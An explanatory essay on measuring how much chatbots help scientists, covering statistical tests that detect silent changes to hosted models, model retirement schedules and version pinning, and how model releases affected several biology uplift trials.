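Chatbots rarely give the same long answer twice, so a different answer in June doesn't prove that the model has changed since January. A tester has to show that the June answers differ from the January ones by more than the January answers differ from each other. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test, a standard method for judging whether two sets of data come from the same source. Applied to one model at two dates, it works as follows:

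1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asked the model to continue them.
2. In January, collect about ten answers to each prompt, or 250 in all, and save them.
3. In June, repeat this with the same prompts and settings.
4. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and calculate the share of positions that match. Do this for pairs within January, pairs within June, and pairs with one answer from each month.
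5. Add the two within-month averages and subtract twice the between-month average. The result is an estimate of the distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy.
6. Shuffle the answers randomly between "January" and "June", recalculate the distance, and repeat many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the model has changed.

Suppose two January answers match in 24% of positions on average, two June answers also match in 24%, and a January answer and a June answer match in only 18%. The distance is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12. If the model had stayed the same, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

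Gao and colleagues tried the test on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, after altering them in known ways. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, but it did much worse with one very mild form of quantization. It almost always detected a swap to a different model, although it caught only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

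They also tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in summer 2024. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Eleven of the 31 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar.

Researchers testing a closed model such as Claude or GPT have no published weights to compare with, so their only reference is a sample of the model's earlier answers, which no one can collect retroactively.

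Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that runs the test every day for 180 days at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect nine alarms even if the model never changes. At 1%, the rate Gao and colleagues used for the commercial endpoints, it should still expect about two. One remedy is to collect a larger sample after an alarm.

Ordinary benchmark scores are a weaker check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models scored almost the same as the originals, so a provider could switch to a cheaper version with little change in scores. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a more efficient alternative to Gao and colleagues' method. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the tester takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the API answers' ranks among the trusted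 answers are uniformly distributed, as expected if the models match. This test can't be used on closed models either, because it requires a copy of the model.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Some APIs will return the probabilities behind an answer as well as the answer itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. The API returns that token with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest candidates, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These numbers fluctuate a little from one request to the next, so the tester repeats the request, for example ten times on each date, and averages them. With n candidates, the test calculates

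S = (1/n) × Σ |average log-probability at date 1 − average log-probability at date 2|

and then uses the same shuffling procedure to judge whether S is larger than chance would produce.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Some changes were tiny, such as a single step of further training. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it would rate a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

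| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Model Equality Testing looks weaker here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments because many of these changes were much smaller. The top two methods are closer in accuracy than they appear, since their confidence intervals overlap, but they differ hugely in cost. The main drawback is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned the necessary probabilities.

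*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most probable next token, so a prompt normally gets the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and small computing differences decide which one appears. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of them appears. The tester finds such prompts by trying short random ones three times each, then samples the chosen prompts 50 times as a baseline.

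The method reached an AUC of 0.9 using five of these prompts and three new answers to each, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, adapted to zero temperature, cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88. The researchers searched 131 inexpensive endpoints and found at least one usable prompt for 78% of them.

With so few new answers, a tester can't reliably detect a change by raising an alarm whenever a token goes missing. If two tokens each appear half the time, three new answers will all show the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³, so a quarter of checks on that prompt would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the results across prompts and, when they monitored live services, counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

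### How often monitored models changed

Both teams tested commercial services. The log-probability team checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The later team used tied prompts to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This second test was short and used a different selection of endpoints, so its higher rate doesn't show that changes became more common.

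Few of these detections have outside confirmation. Four providers that the log-probability team contacted either did not reply or would not give details, although one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. One of the later team's eight cases clearly matches a public changelog, which shows that the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Without a record of what the providers did, nobody can calculate the tests' false-alarm rates in live use.

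The results are more reassuring for a study that uses OpenAI's API directly. The log-probability team followed 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and detected no changes. If the endpoints were independent and the test missed nothing, this rules out a true rate above about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year with 95% confidence. A six-month study could still face up to a one-in-five chance of a change. The same test flagged a change in OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, so where the model is hosted also mattered.

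### From changed answers to changed uplift

The cheapest tests miss some changes that would matter greatly to participants. The test prompt "x" is unlikely to trigger a safety filter designed for questions about viruses, so a provider could tighten that filter without affecting the result. Testing the API would also have missed all three Claude Code problems in 2026. To catch such changes, a team has to test the product its participants use, with prompts that resemble their questions. The most sensitive methods may not work in that product, because an ordinary chatbot account doesn't let the user set the temperature or see token probabilities.

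A test can also detect a change that no scientist would notice. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that log-probability tracking doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Even a large distance between two sets of answers is weak evidence that they differ in quality. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming benchmark (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of models were far apart because they made different mistakes.

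Uplift depends on how people respond to the chatbot as well as on its accuracy. People may reword a question after a refusal, correct a bad answer, or believe a bad answer. None of these drift studies measured people's performance with and without AI at both dates, so their results can't be used to convert a change in test answers into points of uplift.

Suppose the chatbot in the chemists' trial begins to refuse 10% of test questions instead of 2%, an increase like the one a cybersecurity researcher described to Paskov and colleagues. This would barely change the 7-point uplift if the chemists could get answers by rewording their questions, which would take a few minutes. The same increase could remove most of the uplift if the refusals all concerned the one step the chemists can't do without help.

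## Model retirements, new releases and what pinning a version can fix

Providers announce most retirements and releases, so a research team can plan for them, unlike silent updates or bugs. Past release and retirement dates also give some idea of whether a model chosen today will still be available when the last participant finishes.

### How long models have lasted

The table covers selected models released since 2024. Retirement dates come from the providers, chiefly Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Google's developer changelog. Most release dates come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software stays in service. Notice is the time from the retirement announcement to the model's last day on the API.

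| Model | Released | Leaves the API | Notice | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 4 Mar 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 days | 22 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 114 days | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 62 days | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 days | 14 months |
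| GPT-4o, first snapshot | 13 May 2024 | 23 Oct 2026 | 184 days | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 days | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 days | 16 months |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 3 Mar 2026 | 10 Aug 2026 | 94 days | 5 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 103 days | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 29 days | 17 months |
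| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 11 days | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | same day | 2 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 14 days | 2 months |

The median lifetime is 14 months for the twelve Claude snapshots released since the start of 2024 that have a retirement date, past or future. It is about 19 months for OpenAI's general-purpose snapshots from GPT-4o onwards, and 12 months for Google's stable Gemini models, using Google Cloud's dates for most of the older ones. These medians leave out models that don't yet have a retirement date, some of which may last longer. This has little effect on the Anthropic and OpenAI medians, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only comparable model they released between GPT-4o and the end of November 2025 that still has no date.

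Three of the models Google released as stable in 2026 lasted between two and five months, well below its median. A request for a retired Claude model fails with an error message, whereas Google has begun answering requests for some retired models with their successors. Since 8 October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have been answered by Gemini 3.8 Flash. An error would interrupt a study, but the team would know about it within minutes. When Google substitutes a successor, participants carry on working, and a team that logs only the model name it requested would record the wrong model.

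In the autumn 2024 version of its *Model Deprecations*, Anthropic promised six months' notice for most models. It now promises at least 60 days, and recent retirements have come within two days of that minimum. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants such as chat models, but previews may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 it gave GPT-4.1 and the last GPT-4o snapshots only three months, without stating a reason on its list of retirements.

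### How many models a study would have lost

Suppose a study began on 5 December 2025. The next table shows how many of the models available that day were no longer available through the API six and twelve months later. It covers stable, general-purpose text models, excluding previews and specialised variants. A model counts as retired once its last snapshot was gone or Google had redirected its name. The Claude dates come from endoflife.date.

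| Provider | On offer at the start | Retired within 6 months | Retired within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 8 |
| Google | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 34 | 6 (18%) | 20 (59%) |

The twelve-month figure for OpenAI depends heavily on the end date. Six more of those 19 models shut down on 11 December 2026, bringing the total to 14. The start date matters too. Of the 42 models available on 5 June 2026, 15 (36%) had been shut down six months later, twice the share for the study that began in December.

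A team can improve the odds that its model stays available throughout a study by picking a new one. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were their companies' newest models in December 2025, and both stayed available for the full year. But Google closed Gemini 3 Pro Preview, its newest Gemini model at the time, after the study's first three months and redirected the name to version 3.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model that was supposed to be the safer choice, was available for four days less than the full year.

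Ethics review and recruitment take up part of a model's lifespan before a study begins. If a team writes a new Claude model into its protocol on launch day and needs four months for these steps, about ten of the typical 14 months remain. That is enough time for the seven-month schedule described earlier, but not for a year-long study.

### GPT-4o in ChatGPT and in the API

These calendars apply to the API. People who use a model through a chat product can lose access to it much sooner, as GPT-4o users did twice.

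OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The training company LPCentre describes the removal as unexpected and confusing for users. After complaints, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the final removal, announcing it on 29 January 2026 and carrying it out on 13 February.

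The dated GPT-4o snapshots in the API kept working both times OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The first snapshot shut down in October 2026, and the last two will shut down on 14 January 2027, eleven months after GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT. A trial that gave participants ChatGPT accounts in July 2025 so they could use GPT-4o would have lost the model, regained it, and lost it again in February 2026. It could have continued without a break by using one of the later API snapshots instead.

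Switching from ChatGPT to the API halfway through would not have preserved the first trial's conditions. The API offered the version that ChatGPT used, under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, but OpenAI withdrew that alias on 17 February 2026, four days after removing the model from ChatGPT. The remaining snapshots had different training and lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and tools, so participants would in effect have started using a new product.

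Models now normally stay in the API for months after they leave the chat product. GPT-5.1 spent four months in ChatGPT but will have spent almost 17 in the API by its shutdown in April 2027. The blogger Bill Hong wrote in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to leave the menu of Anthropic's chat product on 15 May 2026. It remained in the API until 30 November.

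### The position in December 2026

For each active model, Anthropic publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire it, currently a year after launch for its newest models. For Claude Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027, late enough for a six-month study starting in January 2027 but not a twelve-month one. OpenAI gives no such dates for its active models. If it keeps to its rule of giving six months' notice before retiring a model, they are protected only until early June 2027.

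Google's recent conduct is less reassuring. On 18 September 2026 it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, but said the models were not deprecated. Forty-five days later it announced that it would retire 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and on 1 December it began redirecting requests for them. Google will also retire Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced in October as its most capable model, on 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's changelog. The September restriction would also have prevented any new team from repeating an earlier trial with the same model.

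A model's retirement date can be different when it is bought through a cloud company. In 2025 Microsoft promised to keep generally available OpenAI models on Azure for at least a year after release. Access can also end earlier on one platform than on another. A customer pointed out in the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* that Google listed no shutdown date for that model on its developer API but gave 20 October 2026 on its cloud platform. A study protocol therefore needs to name the platform as well as the snapshot.

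### What a snapshot fixes and what it leaves open

Pinning a study to a model snapshot keeps the weights the same until the snapshot's retirement date. The rest of the system may still change, depending on who runs each part.

If the researchers build their own interface, they control the system prompt and the choice of tools. Search is harder to keep constant, because the provider can alter its search tool and the web changes every day. The provider also controls the serving software and safety filters, so either can change during a study that pins the model version. API accounts have usage limits too, so if sixty scientists share one account, heavy use on one afternoon could cause errors for all of them.

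Providers also retire the software that connects programs to their models. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, a set of functions for building chat assistants, on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. Any study interface that depended on it stopped working that day, although the GPT-5 snapshot behind it was due to remain available for more than three months. Google gave much less time when it replaced its Antigravity agent, which writes code and edits files. It released the new version, with different built-in tools, on 17 September 2026, and the old one was due to shut down on 5 October.

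Providers can also remove the settings that researchers use to check a pinned model. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, and Anthropic removed the setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026. The cheap drift test that relies on tied prompts needs a temperature of zero, so researchers can't use it on Anthropic's current models. Google deprecated its temperature setting in July.

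### Four ways to supply the model

An independent team has the most control it can have over a leading hosted model when it uses an API snapshot behind its own interface. The model itself is cheap. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If sixty scientists each sent five million tokens and received half a million per month, the bill would be $1,800 a month, which is what METR paid for twelve hours of one developer's time in its first trial. Pinning a version doesn't lock in its price, however. The same use would have cost $900 until an introductory price ended on 30 November. The larger expense is paying a programmer to build the interface and repair it whenever the provider changes something. If the interface is clumsier than the chat product that scientists know, the study will also underestimate what the model could do for them.

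Consumer chat products need no programming, and many scientists use them in practice. However, they give researchers the least control, and the provider can remove a model with two weeks' warning. They are suitable for measuring the value of a subscription but rarely for measuring the effect of one model.

A contract with the provider could in principle cover what pinning a snapshot does not. Paskov and colleagues propose that providers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, give identifiers to whole system configurations as well as to models, and let researchers access old snapshots through secure environments. The technical obstacles look modest. OpenAI already tells customers that some may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again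 eventually. It says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this cuts researchers off from models they need for ongoing and comparative studies.

Getting a provider to agree is the harder problem. A company that discovers a way around its biology filter will want to block it immediately and is unlikely to promise to wait until a trial ends. A biology team can probably get no more than a promise to be told the date and nature of each change. Contracts also make the team dependent on a company with an interest in the result. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers' ability to negotiate publication rights depends on their power in the relationship, and the same presumably applies to guarantees about versions.

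Researchers who download an open-weight model don't depend on a provider to keep it available and unchanged. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. GPT-5 leaves the API on 11 December 2026, but a laboratory that downloaded gpt-oss-120b can run it for as long as it has suitable hardware, with the same serving software and either the same filters or no filters. Another team could repeat the trial years later. Gao and colleagues found that answers from hosted open models don't always match those from the published weights, so renting a model from a hosting company loses much of this advantage.

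Open models have generally been weaker than the best hosted ones, so a trial with one may provide little evidence about the product a policymaker is worried about. Such trials are still useful for research on misuse, because nobody can recall an open model after release, and its effect on people who might do harm remains relevant for as long as copies exist.

### Whether experts should be held to one version

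No contract or server can keep a pinned model from becoming outdated during a study. Between 5 June and 5 December 2026, Anthropic released new Claude models on eight dates, Google released new general-purpose Gemini models on seven, and OpenAI released new general-purpose models on six. Scientists in a six-month trial over that period would have read about many of these releases and heard colleagues praise the new models, so a trial that held them to the June model would measure a tool they would no longer choose.

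The difference between model versions can be large. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 in June. In METR's pilot, Fable 5 almost halved the time people needed to reach the same result. A machine-learning researcher pinned to Opus 4.6 for the rest of the year would have had good reason to use Fable 5 anyway.

If participants do that, the estimate no longer measures the pinned model's effect. In the earlier example, version A of a chatbot raises success by 10 percentage points and version B by 25. Suppose the study allows only version A, but 40% of the AI arm secretly use version B. The AI arm's average gain is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 25 = 16 points. If 20% of the control arm also use version B, the controls gain 5 points, and the estimated effect is 16 − 5 = 11 points. This is close to version A's true effect only because the extra 6 points in the AI arm and the 5 points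 in the control arm nearly cancel.

Without a pinned version, a trial can't credit its result to any particular model. This matters for estimating the fixed-model effect, but much less for the current-access effect. Pinning also relies on participants keeping to the version they were given, which becomes doubtful once they work unsupervised for months. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest an amnesty at the end of a study, when participants can admit without penalty that they used forbidden tools. This would at least show how far participants had departed from the pinned version, but excluding everyone who confessed would bring back the self-selection that random assignment had removed.

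The case for pinning is strong for short tasks, because few participants will see a new release before they finish. For long studies of experts, it is better to pin the model for limited periods. The team gives everyone who enrols in the first three months the same snapshot, starts later entrants on a newer one from a preset date, and lets each scientist finish with the version she started on. If the work takes many months, even this may not keep experts on their assigned version, and one biology trial instead added new models as they came out.

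A team with enough participants can measure the effects of a pinned model and of whichever model is current over the same dates. It would assign a third of the scientists to each and a third to the control arm. With 120 scientists, each group would have 40 people instead of the 60 in a two-group study, which would make the confidence interval for each comparison with the control arm about 22% wider.

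## Biology trials in which the available models changed

If a trial adds new models as they come out, participants aren't limited to outdated ones, but the result covers several versions. The best-documented example is the laboratory trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities in synthetic biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

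### How the trial worked

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned all of them at the start, 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. They then came to the laboratory on most weekdays for 39 four-hour sessions. Both arms could use the internet, and the AI arm could also use chatbots.

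Each participant worked alone on five tasks: accurate pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues set a goal for each task but gave no protocol, and allowed unlimited attempts. Scientists who didn't know which arm a sample came from judged whether it met the goal. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production), which together represent making a virus in a laboratory.

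The control arm's tools barely changed over the summer. Its participants worked on laptops that blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, and they agreed not to research the tasks at home. In exit surveys, only 4 of the 76 controls reported using AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions.

At first, participants in the AI arm had access to Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. They could switch among these models at any time. The models ran without safety classifiers, so a provider could not have changed the results by tightening one.

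### When the new models arrived

Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, which Hong and colleagues call day 28 and day 35. These numbers seem to count sessions, not calendar days, because 7 August was the 43rd calendar day of the trial. The 12 weekdays from 7 to 22 August match sessions 28 to 39, which makes 18 August session 35. Active Site also describes the trial as a "39 day study".

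Participants had only the original models for the first 27 of the 39 sessions. GPT-5 was available for at most 12 sessions (31%) and Opus 4.1 for at most 5 (13%). One caption in the paper gives week 5 as the start of GPT-5 use, but OpenAI didn't release the model until 7 August, the first day of week 7. The discrepancy may come from reading session 28 as 28 calendar days.

The paper describes GPT-5 as an addition, but OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT the day it released GPT-5. Participants with ordinary ChatGPT accounts could therefore have lost the OpenAI models they had been learning to use for six weeks. Hong and colleagues don't report what kind of accounts participants had, or whether they could still use o3 and GPT-4.5.

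Luca Righetti of METR, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote that four new frontier models launched during the trial. The paper lists only the models that participants received, so the two accounts are consistent. Righetti doesn't name the four, but they presumably include GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. The others may have come from companies whose models the trial blocked, such as xAI, which makes Grok. By late August 2025, the trial's models were already further behind the market than its two additions suggest.

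### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%). The risk ratio (the AI arm's success rate divided by the control arm's) was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). These data are compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

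Results for cell culture were more encouraging. In the AI arm, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% of controls. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. AI users also needed fewer attempts.

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of falling in that range, and the probability that AI helps is about 86%.

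These figures estimate the current-access effect for the best models from three companies, over eight weeks in which the list of models grew. The comparison is sound for that purpose because everyone started together and both arms worked on the same dates. It would be wrong to cite the results as the uplift from GPT-5, or to assume that they describe only the models available in June.

### Whether participants moved to the new models

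The published data don't show how many participants switched. Hong and colleagues counted the tokens each participant used and reported each company's share of the total, which was 41.7% for OpenAI's models, 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 and 25.7% for Claude. They don't give separate shares for GPT-5 or Opus 4.1, or for the weeks before and after 7 August.

The researchers also didn't analyse the results by model or period. Their statistical plan lists events after randomization that could complicate the comparison, such as participants withdrawing or breaking the rules, but not the release of a new model. They checked whether AI's effect on cell culture depended on reasoning ability, biology experience, earlier experience with AI or use of YouTube. They also found that people who used more tokens weren't significantly more likely to succeed. The researchers recorded chats and the timing of results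 throughout the trial, so the raw data may allow an analysis by period.

Survey responses weakly suggest that the new models didn't greatly change people's experience. Between week 2 and week 8, AI users became less convinced that the chatbots were helping them, although they had both GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 by the end. But they had also moved on to harder tasks, and someone whose cloning has just failed may rate any chatbot poorly. The surveys didn't ask people to rate each model before and after the change.

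### Why later tasks had more exposure to GPT-5

Participants got the tasks in stages. Cloning opened more than a week after cell culture, and RNA measurement opened only at session 23. Tasks that opened later had a larger share of their time after 7 August.

| Task | Days open | Share of that time with GPT-5 | AI arm succeeding | Control arm succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53 | 29% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
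| Molecular cloning | 44 | 35% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 39 | 39% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| RNA measurement | 23 | 66% | 10.4% | 6.6% |

The shares are based on the follow-up times that Hong and colleagues report and on the assumption that participants had GPT-5 from the morning of 7 August. They show when participants could have used the model, not how much they used it.

The two tasks with the most exposure to GPT-5 also had the largest risk ratios, 1.54 for virus production and 1.58 for RNA measurement, compared with 1.25 for cell culture. This is very weak evidence that GPT-5 caused the larger ratios. Only 13 people across both arms succeeded at RNA measurement, and the interval for its risk ratio runs from 0.57 to 4.43. Cloning had more exposure than cell culture but showed no benefit. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and participants could attempt virus production only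 after succeeding at cell culture. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of each task's timing from these other influences.

Comparing results within one task before and after 7 August would also be misleading. Half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture about 31 days after the task opened, a week before GPT-5 became available. The control arm took about 45 days to get that far. So most of the AI users still working on cell culture on 7 August were from the slower half of their arm, while the remaining controls included many people of average skill. Even if GPT-5 had helped, the AI arm could have looked worse than the control arm in the last two weeks because its quicker members had already finished.

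All 153 people started together, so everyone had done 27 sessions of laboratory work when GPT-5 arrived at session 28. Any later improvement in the AI arm could come from the new model or from practice with the chatbots. The control arm shows how much people improved through laboratory practice alone, but not how much better the AI arm would have become at using the old models.

### Why nine completions can't reveal a version effect

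The trial had far fewer successes than its designers expected. They chose the sample size on the assumption that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of AI users would complete the core tasks. With the actual control rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result, and two more completions in the AI arm would have put it ahead.

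Detecting a difference between models is harder still, because only the AI arm used them and only four of its members completed the core tasks. Even a trial much better suited to the purpose could miss a large difference. If 38 people used only the original models from the first day, another 38 used only GPT-5, and GPT-5 tripled the chance of completing the core tasks from 5% to 15%, the expected result would be about two completions with the original models and six with GPT-5. With eight completions in total, chance alone would produce a gap that large in GPT-5's favour about 13% of the time, so a standard test wouldn't count it as significant.

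The real trial was much less informative because everyone could use the original models first, nobody had GPT-5 for more than 12 sessions, and participants chose whether to switch. It could have missed a large benefit from GPT-5, or a loss if people struggled with unfamiliar software.

Cell culture had enough successes for a better comparison, but most of the AI arm's 53 successes came before GPT-5 became available. The task with the most exposure to GPT-5 had only eight successes in the AI arm. Intermediate steps would provide more data, since many participants who failed a task completed part of it. But comparing models on those steps would have the same problems of practice and of quicker participants finishing early.

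Righetti writes that once a team has recruited its participants, giving them another model is straightforward, and most of the trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed. Although the model is easy to provide, measuring its separate effect requires more participants or more outcomes from each one.

### Novices working on computers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a study of 57 novices in which a model was also added partway through. The study was run by Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Participants answered biology questions or completed coding tasks, with no laboratory work. When they had AI access, they could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others.

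Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, and the researchers added it to the list of models. They give no calendar dates, but Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025, so the midpoint was probably in late May. The ten participants without a science background worked for two months. If they started when data collection began, they would have worked from about late April to late June.

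AI had a much larger effect than in the laboratory. Accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5, so the researchers' description of "4.16 times more accurate" mistakes an odds ratio for a ratio of accuracies.

Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, and the researchers say that an analysis showed no significant effect on the results. If the 11% refers to all 57 participants, about six people used the model, and they chose it themselves. With so few users, the analysis could have missed even a large advantage. The low uptake is more informative than the analysis because it means that the overall estimate mostly describes the older models. That conclusion is less certain for the last two weeks of the Active Site trial.

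The design gave some protection against changes over time. The ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI on successive tasks, so both conditions included work from before and after Opus 4 arrived. They also worked on whichever set of questions had the fewest completed tasks. The researchers adopted this rule partly so that a change during the study wouldn't affect one set much more than the others. Releasing laboratory tasks one after another had the opposite effect. The question sets weren't fully protected, however, because the researchers stopped using one early after participants found some of its questions online. Its results probably disproportionately reflect the models available at the start.

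Better models also don't necessarily improve their users' results. On a test of molecular biology techniques, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model working alone scored 49%. A newer model could score considerably higher alone without raising novices' scores, if they overrule its correct answers or ask it the wrong questions.

### A change before the trial began

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory changed the AI tool while they were still developing the study reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). They first asked volunteers to work with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech as well as text, because they thought untrained people would find spoken and visual instructions easier to follow. Volunteers found the interface distracting and mostly relied on text. The chatbot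 also kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

For the final version of the pilot, the team switched to OpenAI's o1 model with "deep research", a mode that searches the web and writes long reports. The switch seemed to solve the earlier problems, but people then lost time reading answers that were too detailed.

Ten employees with no laboratory experience then tried to get bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. After up to two attempts, four AI users and three controls had completed the steps. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three AI users and two controls. The researchers helped people who were stuck, so these figures probably overstate what either group could have done alone. With five people in each group, a difference of one person provides almost no evidence about uplift.

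All five AI users had the same version, so the change didn't mix two treatments in the final comparison. But some of the team's experience of how people use the chatbot came from a version that the final participants never used. A larger trial could have the same problem if it set task difficulty with a pilot and the provider changed the product before enrollment began.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a change to the interface alone could raise or lower uplift. Their experience makes that plausible but doesn't test it, since they changed the model and the interface together. They also relied on volunteers' comments and their own observations rather than randomly assigning people to the two versions. Still, they describe a problem that most benchmarks would miss: a model's instructions can be correct but slow people down because they are too long to use at a laboratory bench.

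### What applies to trained scientists

Studies of experts have the same problems with timing and sample size. A model that becomes available in the last third of a study can affect only the work still unfinished. Expert studies will usually have fewer participants, and Righetti expects success to be harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established protocol. These studies may therefore have even less power to distinguish one model version's effect from another's.

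The size of the uplift for novices doesn't carry over to experts, and neither does the effect of a better model. In the cloning task, chatbots often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users requested materials sooner than controls but got the request right at about the same rate. A model that made fewer of these mistakes might help novices a great deal, but it would mainly save time for a molecular biologist, who would have caught many of them anyway. On a difficult research question, an expert could gain more than a novice, because only the expert might recognise that the newer model's answer was better and know what to ask next.

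Novices may also be a poor guide to how quickly scientists would switch models. Only 11% of participants in the computer-based study used Opus 4, but the participants were working on assigned tasks in a field they knew little about. Scientists who use AI every day have more reason to try a new model and can compare it with the old one on problems they understand.

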